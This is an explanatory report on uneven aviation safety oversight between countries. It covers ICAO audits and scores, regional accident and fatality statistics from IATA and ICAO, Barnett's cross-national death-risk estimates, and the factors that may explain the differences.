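# Uneven aviation safety oversight across countries and the tools used against it

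## Who is responsible for the safety of a foreign airline?

Aviation safety oversight is a government's work to ensure that airlines, aircraft, crews and airports follow its safety laws. Under international law, each country is responsible for overseeing its own airlines, wherever they fly, and other countries mostly accept the result. Each country's civil aviation authority licenses pilots, certifies airlines and aircraft, inspects them afterwards and grounds them if necessary. Some authorities have enough trained inspectors and the legal power to stop an airline from flying. Others have too few inspectors, work under outdated laws, or rarely penalise violations. A passenger on a foreign airline therefore relies on another country's government for oversight that she cannot see.

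The arrangement is based on the Chicago Convention, a treaty that governments signed on 7 December 1944. Its purpose was to let civil aviation develop "in a safe and orderly manner" (preamble, ICAO, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 2000). The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum standards for aviation in 19 annexes to the treaty, but it does not license or inspect airlines.

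### One flight, three authorities

If an airline based in Kenya leases a jet registered in Ireland and flies it from Nairobi to Mumbai, the Kenyan, Irish and Indian governments all have duties or rights over the aircraft.

Kenya is the State of the Operator, which ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) defines as the country where the airline has its principal place of business. Kenya's aviation authority issues the air operator certificate, the licence the airline needs to carry paying passengers. Before issuing it, the authority should read the airline's operations and maintenance manuals, assess its key managers, visit the company and have it correct any problems. Afterwards, the authority must keep inspecting the airline. It must also make sure the airline keeps the jet airworthy, even though the jet is not registered in Kenya.

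As the State of Registry, Ireland issues the certificate of airworthiness and is responsible for the aircraft's condition throughout its service life. Under Article 32 of the Convention, Ireland must also have issued the pilots' licences or accepted them as valid, so a captain with a Kenyan licence needs Irish recognition to fly this jet. The two countries can formally agree to transfer some of these duties to Kenya.

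India, the country of arrival, has the fewest duties and sees the least of the airline's operations. Article 12 requires it to make every aircraft over its territory obey its rules of flight. Article 16 lets its officials search a foreign aircraft on landing or departure and inspect its documents, provided they cause no unreasonable delay. An inspector in Mumbai can find a worn tyre or an expired licence, but she cannot find out while the jet is at the gate whether anyone in Nairobi has looked at the airline's maintenance records in the past year. India does have one strong power, since Article 6 requires scheduled international flights to have the permission of the country they enter.

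Wet leases and code-shares can hide which country's authority is responsible for a flight's safety. In a wet lease, an airline hires an aircraft with its crew, maintenance and insurance from another airline. In a code-share, an airline sells seats under its own flight number on a flight that another airline operates. Either way, the airline named on the ticket may be from a well-supervised country while the crew works for an airline from another country.

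### The bargain in the Chicago Convention

If India had to examine every foreign aircraft and pilot from scratch, international air travel would barely function. Article 33 therefore requires each state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of the others, provided that the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A standard in Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, extends the same conditional recognition to air operator certificates.

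Article 38 of the treaty lets a state depart from a standard it cannot or does not want to follow, but the state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO's Council then passes the notice on to all other states. ICAO reads Article 40 to mean that if a state's requirements fall below the standard, aircraft and crews with its certificates may fly abroad only with the permission of each country they enter.

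This gives a weak authority little reason to be candid, because its airlines can lose access to foreign airports if it declares a shortfall, and nothing happens if it doesn't until somebody checks. Authorities probably fail to declare shortfalls more from lack of capacity than by choice, since comparing national rules with thousands of provisions takes lawyers and engineers that small authorities lack. In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and reporting them to ICAO. Eighty per cent had trouble identifying the significant differences and publishing them for pilots and airlines.

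A larger weakness is that the condition in Article 33 covers only the requirements under which a state issues a certificate, not their enforcement. A government can copy ICAO's standards into its law, issue certificates and never send out an inspector, and on paper those certificates qualify for recognition everywhere. For the treaty's first half-century, ICAO had no regular way to check this. Its Assembly acknowledged in 1992 that the standards depend on effective government oversight, and in 1998 it ordered regular, mandatory audits of all member states. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) began the following year with personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO later widened it to air traffic services, aerodromes and accident investigation.

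### The eight critical elements

Before ICAO could audit governments, it had to define a working oversight system. It listed eight critical elements, which are now part of Annex 19, on safety management. The examples below come mostly from ICAO's guidance to states.

1. *Primary aviation legislation.* Parliament passes a law that creates the authority and gives it powers. One necessary clause lets an inspector enter an airline's premises and read its records; another lets the authority suspend a licence.
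2. *Specific operating regulations.* Detailed rules turn the annexes into national law. One such rule obliges an airline to submit its operations manual before it can get a certificate. The rules have to follow every change in the annexes. ICAO set 26 November 2026, for instance, as the date of application for an amendment to Annex 19 that extends what states must do to manage safety.
3. *State system and functions.* The country has an authority with a budget, enough staff and no conflict of interest. ICAO warns against a practice found in some small states, where the authority borrows employees of a state-owned service provider to carry out basic inspections.
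4. *Qualified technical personnel.* A new inspector watches a senior colleague, then works under supervision, and signs off an airline alone only after passing an assessment.
5. *Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information.* Inspectors have a handbook that tells them who checks what, how and when. They also have a car to reach the airport and an internet connection.
6. *Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval.* The authority actually goes through the steps before it issues a certificate, and keeps the completed checklists to prove it.
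7. *Surveillance.* After certification it goes on inspecting, to a plan and also unannounced, for example to see whether an airline has really repaired what it said it had repaired.
8. *Resolution of safety issues.* When an inspector finds a fault, the authority sets a deadline and verifies the repair. If the airline lets the deadline pass, the authority restricts its operations, fines it or suspends its certificate.

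ICAO calls the first five elements "establishment" elements and the last three "implementation" elements. A government can put most of the first group in place with money, consultants and a parliamentary vote. The last three require officials to refuse or punish somebody, perhaps the national airline.

### How a USOAP audit works

ICAO chooses which states to audit based on risk, considering earlier results, the amount of aviation activity, past deferrals and progress on known deficiencies (ICAO, 2026). The state first submits information about its aviation system through an online platform. A team then visits the authority, typically for about two weeks, and works through a standard list of protocol questions, which numbered 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of the eight elements and to one of eight subject areas, such as aircraft operations or accident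 investigation.

The state must prove that it complies. If the auditors cannot obtain sufficient evidence of compliance, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The state then draws up a corrective action plan, and the mark changes only once ICAO has verified the correction. ICAO can verify a new law or manual from its headquarters in Montréal, but it sends a validation mission to check most matters of practice.

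From the marks ICAO calculates the effective implementation score:

Effective implementation (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

An imaginary state neither designs nor builds aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it and 700 remain. If the auditors mark 483 of those satisfactory, the state scores 483 ÷ 700, or 69 per cent.

The formula counts all questions equally, so the overall score can hide weak implementation. Suppose a state satisfies 333 of 400 questions (83 per cent) on the first five elements, but only 150 of 300 (50 per cent) on the three implementation elements, which are certification, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. It still satisfies 483 of 700 questions and scores 69 per cent overall. Such a state has decent laws, but its authority seldom acts on them. ICAO is aware of the problem and computes two further scores for each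 state, one for the three implementation elements alone and one for a set of priority questions highly relevant to operational safety.

### What the world's scores look like

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the actual global average for 2025 was also 69 per cent. It named the three weakest areas as resolving identified safety issues, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and carrying out surveillance and inspections.

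At the end of 2024, across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison, resolution of safety issues averaged 57.1 per cent, surveillance 63.1 and qualified personnel 63.2, compared with 78.3 for primary legislation. The score for qualified personnel had risen by 14.7 points since 2014, while the score for resolution of safety issues had risen by only 2. Countries have improved at writing rules and training people much faster than at making airlines comply.

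About 45 per cent of states had not completed a comprehensive programme for the surveillance of their airlines, and roughly 40 per cent had no procedure for graduated penalties when an airline fails to correct a known deficiency in time. The staffing problem underlies both failures. Some 45 per cent of states do not make sure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people. Good inspectors can usually earn more at the airlines they inspect, and ICAO points to higher pay in the industry and even in other state bodies.

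Progress is also less steady than the rising average suggests. When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before, it found that 50 scores had risen, by about 21 points on average, and 39 had fallen, by about 15. Some scores may have fallen because of new questions or a stricter audit team. Still, so many large drops suggest that an authority can lose its capacity within a few years, for instance when a handful of experienced inspectors leave.

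### Why a score is not an airline rating

A USOAP score measures a government's safety oversight. ICAO's auditors do not examine airlines, and ICAO refers travellers asking about a particular carrier to the advisories of national or regional authorities. An airline in a country with a poor score may train its crews and maintain its aircraft well above what its authority requires, while a careless airline can operate for a while under a good authority. A low score means that the outside check on an airline is weak or missing, so its safety depends on its own management. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the same principle when it rates foreign countries. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page describes the programme as assessing a country's ability to meet the standards, not that of individual carriers.

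The overall score is a rough measure even of the authority. It combines the supervision of airlines with search and rescue, aerodromes and accident investigation, so two countries with the same total can differ widely in the areas that affect a passenger on a foreign flight. At the end of 2024, the world average was 82.5 per cent for airworthiness and 56.1 per cent for accident investigation.

Scores can also be old. In an April 2026 list of aerodrome scores in Asia and the Pacific, ICAO gave Singapore 100 per cent, the Republic of Korea 98.25 per cent and Micronesia 0.93 per cent, but Korea's score came from an audit in May 2008 and Micronesia's from a visit in 2010. The scores are a reasonable guide to which governments have built an oversight system at all, but a poor guide to small differences between countries or to what an authority did last year.

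### When ICAO raises the alarm, and what it can do

ICAO has a separate warning for urgent cases, called a significant safety concern. Under the definition in ICAO's public notice, a state has one when it lets an authorisation holder that does not meet the minimum requirements use the authorisation, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The typical case would be an airline flying on a certificate that the authority issued without proper checks. No particular score triggers the warning, so a state that scores badly because it lacks manuals and training plans may not have a significant safety concern.

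ICAO issued a significant safety concern (SSC) against Thailand in 2015. According to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, the country had reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria in an audit that January, with problems in areas including personnel licensing and training, and its Department of Civil Aviation then failed to fix the shortcomings.

The definition refers to an immediate risk, but ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the public website with every audited state's scores, warns that a concern does not necessarily point to a deficiency in any particular airline, aircraft or airport. Both statements can be true because ICAO has established only that the authority is letting operators fly without adequate assurance that they meet the standards. Other countries have good reason to worry about all of these operators because no one knows which, if any, would fail a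 proper check.

ICAO gives the full technical findings to the state concerned and to every other member, and publishes the state's name. It sends a validation mission once it has enough information to suggest that the state has solved the problem. Its other powers are limited, and it cannot revoke a certificate, fine a government or ground an aircraft. Article 54 of the Convention requires its Council to report breaches to the member states and, if the offending state does nothing, to the Assembly. Under Articles 84 to 88, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. But that procedure starts with a dispute between states, and such disputes are seldom about a run-down inspectorate.

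Even ICAO's audits depend on states' cooperation. In 2025 ICAO completed 15 audits and four on-site validation missions, while seven more planned visits were postponed at the states' request. At the end of 2024, six members had never been audited: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. If a state ignores a formal request for information, ICAO can issue a finding or a significant safety concern, which amounts to more publicity. The countries an airline flies to decide whether a warning has any consequence for it. They can inspect its aircraft more often, restrict its flights, refuse it entry or do nothing.

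## How much do accident rates differ between regions?

From 2021 to 2025, airlines based in Africa had on average 9.37 accidents per million flights, and airlines based in North Asia, which is mostly China, had 0.18. Both figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA) safety report released in March 2026. IATA represents more than 370 airlines, but it also counts accidents at non-member airlines. It assigns each accident to the airline's home region, wherever it happened, which suits a comparison of oversight because an airline's home country is responsible for overseeing it.

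The accident rates below are per million flights. The five-year fatality risks come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

| Home region of the airline | Accidents, 2025 | Accident rate, 2025 | Accident rate, 2021–2025 | Fatality risk, 2025 | Fatality risk, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 7.86 | 9.37 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and some neighbours) | 4 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
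| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| North America | 16 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Europe | 11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| World | 51 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

An accident here can be anything from a tail scraped on the runway, the most common kind in 2025, to a crash without survivors. IATA therefore also calculates a fatality risk. For each accident it takes the share of people on board who died, adds up the shares and divides by the number of flights:

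Fatality risk = sum of the shares killed ÷ flights in millions

A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, however many people the aircraft carried. North America's 2025 figure of 0.21 per million flights comes from two such crashes in about 9.5 million flights. In one, a PSA Airlines jet with 64 people on board collided with a helicopter near Washington. In the other, a UPS freighter crashed with a crew of three.

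Regions can rank differently on accident rate and fatality risk. Asia-Pacific airlines had slightly fewer accidents per flight than European ones over the five years, but their fatality risk was 14 times as high.

### How much one year can prove

Africa's accident rate fell from 12.13 per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, while its fatality risk rose from zero to 2.19. Neither change is good evidence that African aviation became safer or more dangerous. The 2025 rate rests on seven accidents in about 0.89 million flights (7 ÷ 7.86), and such small numbers vary a lot by chance.

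The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, in *Airlines as Baseball Players*, gives a simple example. Suppose that fatal accidents happen at random, one a year on average. In any particular year there is then a 37 per cent chance of none, 37 per cent of one, 18 per cent of two and 8 per cent of three or more. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of *k* events when the long-run average is λ:

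P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Africa's accident count is known, but its long-run average has to be estimated from that count. An average of 2.8 accidents a year would give a 2.5 per cent chance of seven or more in a year, and an average of 14.4 would give the same chance of seven or fewer. These two averages are the limits of a 95 per cent interval. Dividing them by 0.89 million flights gives a range of roughly 3 to 16 accidents per million flights, and the 2024 rate is well within it.

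Five years of data narrow the range. Africa had about eight accidents a year from 2021 to 2025, or about 40 in total, and the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 7 to 13 per million. But a five-year average reacts slowly to change. If an authority stopped inspecting last year, the effect would barely show in its region's rate.

Some regional differences are far too large to be due to chance. North Asia's single accident in 2025 is compatible with a rate of at most about 0.9 per million, well below Africa's lower limit of 3. But the 2025 intervals for Latin America (about 0.6 to 4.1) and North America (about 1.0 to 2.7) overlap so much that their order in that year's table is not meaningful.

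Rates for smaller categories fluctuate even more. The accident rate for turboprops of airlines in the Commonwealth of Independent States rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 in 2025, when they had four accidents in roughly 62,000 flights. IATA also revises its data. IATA (2025) first gave North America 12 accidents and a rate of 1.20 for 2024, but a year later, using new accident criteria and new flight counts, it gave 14 accidents and a rate of 1.49.

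### Why ICAO and IATA publish different totals

ICAO counted more accidents than IATA in 2025, but only half as many fatal ones.

| | IATA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, 2025 | 51 | 85 |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 4 |
| Deaths | 394 on board, 35 others | 387 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.32 | 2.2 |
| Flights covered | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, including charters | Scheduled commercial flights |
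| Minimum aircraft weight | 5,700 kg | Over 5,700 kg |
| Minimum cost of damage | $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower | None |
| Non-fatal injuries | Do not count | Serious injuries count |

ICAO's total is higher mainly because it includes less serious events. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which covers accident investigation, counts an event as an accident if someone is seriously injured or the aircraft needs major structural repairs, whatever the cost. For example, an event counts if a flight attendant breaks a leg in turbulence. IATA requires a death, costly structural damage or the loss of the aircraft, though it can add other events that its experts consider relevant. Lithuania's Safety Investigation Division also points out in *IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) that IATA does not separate accidents from serious incidents.

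IATA's global rate fell from 3.72 accidents per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025. The true improvement is probably larger, because IATA has not adjusted its damage threshold for inflation since 2005 and so now counts accidents with lighter damage than it did then.

The most likely reason IATA counted more fatal accidents than ICAO is that IATA includes charter, repositioning and humanitarian flights, whereas ICAO covers only scheduled services. This difference cannot explain everything, though, because for 2024, the year before, ICAO (2025) counted ten fatal accidents and IATA only seven.

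Deaths on the ground also complicate comparisons because ICAO and IATA count them differently. The worst crash of 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad, killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. ICAO's figure of 260 includes both groups, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA lists the 19 ground deaths separately and leaves them out of its fatality risk.

Regional figures can also conflict. IATA gives African airlines a fatality risk of zero for 2024, while ICAO's breakdown, reported in Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*, lists one fatal accident with two deaths in Eastern and Southern Africa. Both may be right, since IATA counts only deaths on board and groups accidents by the airline's home region. Comparisons between regions or years should use figures from a single organisation.

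### What a regional average hides

Few African airlines are likely to have a risk close to the African average, which was 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025. IATA's members in Africa had 1.60 accidents per million flights that year, and the other African airlines had 22.62. These rates imply one accident in about 625,000 flights by members and six in about 265,000 by the others. The members' rate is rough, because a second accident would have doubled it, but most flights by African airlines were evidently on carriers with a much better record than the average.

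IATA membership may not explain the difference in accident rates. Members undergo an industry audit, but they may also differ from other airlines in size, routes and aircraft. In Asia-Pacific, members had a higher accident rate than non-members in 2025 (1.08 against 0.50).

Accident rates within Africa also differ by type of aircraft. Over the five years, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights and a fatality risk of 0.00, while their turboprops had 14.40 accidents per million flights and a fatality risk of 4.12. The African average therefore greatly overstates the risk of a jet flight between two large cities.

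Regions also combine countries with very different aviation authorities. The six Asia-Pacific accidents that IATA recorded for 2025 involved airlines from India, Vietnam, Myanmar and South Korea. Countries would be a better unit than regions for studying government oversight.

### Barnett's estimates of passenger death risk

Barnett has compared countries since before 2000. He groups data by nation because governments set the main safety rules for airlines and airports, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. But most single countries have too few crashes for a reliable rate. Malaysian airlines, for example, had no passenger deaths from 2000 to 2007 and then had many. Over the full 2000–2014 period, Barnett (2019) found no statistically significant difference between Malaysia and similar countries in *World Airline Safety*. He therefore pools countries into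 groups, originally by economic development, and assigns each death to the airline's home country.

In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, Barnett (2010) first measured death risk per flight, the probability that a passenger who picks a scheduled flight at random will die on it. Like IATA's fatality risk, this measure weights each crash by the share of people killed. For 2000–2007, the risk was 1 in 14 million in traditional rich countries, 1 in 2 million in "advancing" countries such as Brazil, China and Singapore, and 1 in 800,000 in the remaining developing countries. Chance could explain the differences within these groups but not those between them.

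The often-quoted ratio of 13 comes from the publisher's summary of that study, INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010). It compares all developing countries, as one group, with rich countries. The advancing countries alone had 7 times the rich countries' risk, and the poorest group had about 17 times. Barnett described the contrast as one "between safe and very safe".

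Barnett later preferred death risk per boarding, which is passengers killed divided by passengers carried. He showed in *Airline Safety* that from 2008 to 2017, aircraft in fatal accidents had 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on scheduled flights in general. A measure that counts every flight equally therefore overstates the risk to the typical passenger, who is on a larger aircraft.

| Period and measure | Lowest-risk group | Middle group | Highest-risk group | Highest ÷ lowest |
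|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007, per flight | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 | about 17 |
| 2008–2017, per flight | 1 in 24.3 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 800,000 | about 30 |
| 2008–2017, per boarding | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million | about 28 |
| 2018–2022, per boarding | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 2.2 million | 36.5 |

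Barnett changed the groups for the 2008–2017 figures after seeing the results. China's airlines had a death risk of 1 in 79.6 million boardings and Eastern Europe's had no deaths, so he moved both into the safest group. This made the groups more uniform but widened the gap between them. With the old groups, the death risk per boarding on airlines from the least developed countries would have been about 22 times that on airlines from rich countries.

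The position of the middle group, the advancing countries, has been unstable. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) reports that they had almost caught up with the rich countries in 2008–2012, with 1 death per 16 million boardings compared with 1 per 18 million in the rich countries. Over the full decade they were clearly behind again, but in 2018–2022 they matched the rich countries.

In their study of 2018–2022, Barnett and Jan Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by their safety records, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The first tier contains the United States, most of Europe, China, Japan and a few others. The second includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Turkey, and every other country is in the third. Airlines in the third tier had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those in the first.

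A single crash can also change that number a lot. Of the 153 passengers who died in the first two tiers, 123 were on one China Eastern flight in 2022. If that flight had landed safely, the first tier's risk would have been less than a fifth as high and the ratio more than five times as large.

Travellers can't use these averages to choose an airline for a given route. Barnett found that on flights between rich and poorer countries from 2000 to 2014, the death risk was 1 in 2 million on rich-country airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on airlines from poorer countries, so the latter were at least as safe where the two groups competed.

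### How the ratio can grow while everyone becomes safer

From 2008–2017 to 2018–2022, deaths per 100 million boardings fell from about 3 to 1.25 in the lowest-risk group, or by nearly 60 per cent, and from about 83 to 46 in the highest-risk group, or by 45 per cent. Because the safer group improved by a larger percentage, the ratio between the two rates rose from 28 to 36.5, even though the absolute difference shrank from 80 to 44. The membership of the groups also changed somewhat, which may account for part of the increase in the ratio.

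The earlier ratio of 13 is per flight and covers all developing countries, while the later ratio of 36.5 is per boarding and covers only the third tier. The difference between them therefore doesn't mean that the gap nearly tripled.

The risk per flight in the least developed countries was 1 in 800,000 in both 2000–2007 and 2008–2017. The risk per boarding fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–2017, probably because fatal crashes increasingly involved small aircraft. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, called it troubling that these countries had not narrowed the gap with other countries despite having more room for improvement.

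The absolute risk matters more to a passenger than the ratio between tiers. At 1 in 2.2 million per boarding, someone who boarded a third-tier airline every day would fly for about 6,000 years on average before dying in a crash. The ratio is useful to governments because it measures how many deaths they could prevent with methods that other countries already use. If third-tier airlines had matched the first tier in 2018–2022, about 97 per cent of their passenger deaths would not have happened.

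## Why do the rates differ?

Countries with high accident rates tend to have several disadvantages at once, such as small aircraft, poor runways, too few inspectors and low pay for officials. This makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes to the gap. Some clearly have too small an effect to explain all of it, and the effect of aircraft type is the easiest to calculate.

### How much the type of aircraft explains

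Turboprops, whose turbine engines drive propellers, had almost four times as many accidents per flight as jets worldwide from 2021 to 2025, and African airlines use them far more than most. The overall accident rate is an average of the jet and turboprop rates, weighted by flights. IATA's five-year African rates (5.37 accidents per million flights for jets, 14.40 for turboprops and 9.37 overall) therefore imply the turboprop share of flights, *s*:

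5.37 × (1 − s) + 14.40 × s = 9.37

s = (9.37 − 5.37) ÷ (14.40 − 5.37) = 44 per cent

The same calculation gives 11 per cent for the world. Either set of accident rates can then be combined with either mix of aircraft.

| | Jet rate | Turboprop rate | Turboprop share | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, actual | 5.37 | 14.40 | 44% | 9.37 |
| Africa with the world's mix | 5.37 | 14.40 | 11% | 6.3 |
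| World with Africa's mix | 0.98 | 3.70 | 44% | 2.2 |
| World, actual | 0.98 | 3.70 | 11% | 1.27 |

With the world's mix of jets and turboprops, Africa would have had about 3 fewer accidents per million flights, which is a little over a third of the actual gap of 8.1. But giving the world Africa's mix adds only 0.9 accidents per million flights, or 11 per cent of the gap, because the safety difference between turboprops and jets is much smaller elsewhere than in Africa. Most of the gap remains by either calculation. African jets had 5.5 times the world's jet accident rate, and African turboprops had 3.9 times the world's turboprop rate.

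The calculation assumes that IATA's five-year averages are weighted by flights and that a different mix of aircraft would leave each type's accident rate unchanged. The second assumption is weaker because turboprops often fly to small towns with short or unpaved runways, where a jet might do no better or could not land at all. Part of the apparent effect of aircraft type therefore comes from airports and terrain. The African rates are also based on only about three jet accidents and five turboprop accidents a year.

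The mix of jets and turboprops seems to matter more for deaths, because all of Africa's fatality risk over the five years came from turboprops. With the world's mix, Africa's overall fatality risk would have been about 0.44 instead of 1.83, closing four fifths of the gap with the world average of 0.12. But the lack of fatal jet crashes may be luck. African airlines made only about 2.4 million jet flights in that time, and even at four times the world's average risk they would have had roughly a 30 per cent chance of no fatal crash.

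### Airports, terrain and weather

Final approach and landing take up 4 per cent of a typical flight but accounted for 36 per cent of fatal accidents from 2002 to 2011, according to Boeing figures in Oster, Strong and Zorn's *Analyzing aviation safety* (2013). Runways and landing aids should therefore matter a great deal. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of the world's accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. Governments also oversee airports less well than aircraft. In ICAO's audit results for 2022 to 2024, aerodromes averaged 66 per cent, well below airworthiness.

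If airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of African accidents too, preventing all of those accidents would have cut Africa's accident rate from 9.37 to 7.9, closing less than a fifth of the gap with the world average. The African share may well be higher, but even if it were half, the remaining rate would be 3.7 times the world average.

Crash rates may depend on where an airline flies as well as on the airline itself. Barnett found that on routes between rich and poorer countries, rich-country airlines were no safer than poorer-country ones. Both groups used the same airports and air traffic control on these routes, which could explain why the usual gap disappeared. But perhaps only the better airlines of poorer countries fly them, and the comparison rests on few crashes. Country-level data can't separate the effect of place from that of the airline, since Barnett calculated that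 counting each accident against the country where it happened, instead of the airline's home country, would have given nearly identical results for 2000–2007.

Alaska shows how terrain and weather might affect safety under a single regulator. Among small American commuter and air-taxi operators, pilot error started 83 per cent of fatal accidents in Alaska from 1990 to 2011, compared with 64 per cent in the rest of the country. These percentages describe how accidents began, not how often they happened. Oster and colleagues consider the difference poorly understood, but they point to bad weather, mountains, unpaved runways and a lack of navigation aids, which may leave less room for a pilot's mistakes. Spending money on safety equipment can offset some of the danger. Devices that warn pilots of approaching ground have almost eliminated crashes of intact, controllable aircraft into terrain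 among the aircraft that carry them.

*Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) tested weather in a regression covering 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and found no significant effect. It measured weather as precipitation in freezing months, which is zero for Indonesia, Colombia and every other tropical country in the sample. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of thunderstorms or monsoons.

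### National income and the shortage of inspectors

In the same regression, countries with $10,000 more income per head had about six fewer accidents over the 43 years, after adjustment for the number of flights, weather and a measure of culture. That figure is hard to interpret because the model applies the same six-accident difference to every country, although the United States had 1,335 accidents in the period and Suriname had 7.

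Enomoto and Geisler used income partly as a substitute for missing data on airports and training, but it is a poor one. Where they had data, income per head correlated only weakly with investment in airports (0.14 across 24 countries) and with spending on airport maintenance (0.05 across 15 countries).

Countries with similar incomes can have very different accident rates. In Enomoto and Geisler's data, China had 2.3 accidents per million flights, Indonesia 24.5 and the Philippines 27.0, although average income per head was between about $4,600 and $6,200 in all three. Some of China's early accidents may be missing, and the accident counts include corporate jets and military transports whose flights are not in the flight totals. These problems alone probably don't explain a tenfold difference.

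An airline's finances may also affect its safety, though the evidence is mixed. Oster and colleagues review several studies in which small and medium-sized airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents, while the relationship was weak or absent for large airlines. Among the smallest Canadian airlines, those with higher profits had more accidents, apparently because spending more on maintenance reduced both profits and accidents.

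Income affects oversight mainly through pay, because airlines can usually offer inspectors more than an authority does. AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007) reported that, of the first 53 states ICAO audited under its broader system, about half had too few flight operations inspectors and 40 per cent did not adequately review an airline's training manuals before certifying it. An authority with too few inspectors has to skip some of this work, however good its laws are. Staff shortages are therefore best seen as one way poverty weakens oversight, rather than as a separate cause of the gap.

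### Do countries with better oversight have fewer accidents?

Accident rates differ between regions, but it is much harder to say how much of the difference comes from oversight. The 2007 *President's Message* also described an ICAO analysis in which regions with weaker licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety deficiencies had higher accident rates, a relationship that was "extraordinarily strong". But with only a few regions, anything that distinguishes Africa from Europe, including income and aircraft type, will produce a strong correlation.

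*A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) reported that ICAO staff saw the same link between poor audit results and the nations and regions with the worst safety records. ICAO's *2011 State of Global Aviation Safety* repeated the finding and also showed that states with more air traffic tend to have higher audit scores. This complicates the comparison, because a large airline industry can pay for modern aircraft, simulators and experienced crews as well as a good aviation authority.

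A better test compares individual countries and adjusts for such differences. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that states with higher compliance with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. A journal version with the same title (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, and found that national income and population were also associated with fatality rates.

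The adjustment for income is essential. Suppose that ten more points of compliance cut accidents by 5 per cent, and that countries scoring ten points higher are also richer and have better aircraft and runways, which cut accidents by a further 15 per cent. A comparison that ignored income would show 19 per cent fewer accidents in the higher-scoring countries (1 − 0.95 × 0.85), and oversight would seem almost four times as effective as it is.

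Spence's results make it unlikely that wealth or chance explains the whole association. They are weaker evidence that oversight causes the difference in rates, because two countries with equal incomes can still differ in the quality of their governments. Countries with effective governments tend to have higher oversight scores, a link that *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) examines with a structural model. Such governments may also build better airports and train better air traffic controllers, so some of the apparent benefit of oversight could come from the airports and controllers.

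Other errors can instead make the effect of oversight look smaller than it is. Audit scores measure oversight only roughly, and random error in a measure usually has this result. A serious crash can also prompt a government to reform its aviation authority. The country then has a good score and a bad accident record in the same dataset, although the reform came after the crash.

Comparing accidents before and after a rule change within one country avoids many of these problems, because income, terrain and culture stay roughly the same. In 1997 the FAA moved American commuter airlines with aircraft of 10 to 30 seats to the stricter rules for large airlines, which required more crew training and rest. Fatal accidents in scheduled service under the looser rules fell from 3.5 a year in 1990–1997 to 0.8 in 1998–2005, according to Oster and colleagues. Much of that fall occurred because airlines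 left the category. But the accident rate of the large-airline category did not detectably rise when they joined it, which suggests that they had become safer or were already safe enough not to affect it. Unscheduled operators, which the change did not cover, also improved, from 8.0 fatal accidents a year to 4.4, so the new rules explain only part of the improvement.

Oversight therefore probably has a real effect on accidents, but these studies give no reliable estimate of its size.

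### Political interference and corruption

An aviation authority with enough inspectors may still be unable to act, for example if a minister overrules them when they want to ground the national airline. The World Bank's government effectiveness index, which runs from −2.5 to +2.5, partly measures the civil service's independence from political pressure. Sub-Saharan Africa scores about −0.75 and advanced economies about 1.4, according to figures published by the OPEC Fund. The index also covers public services and policy in general, so it can't show how often politicians interfere with aviation inspectors.

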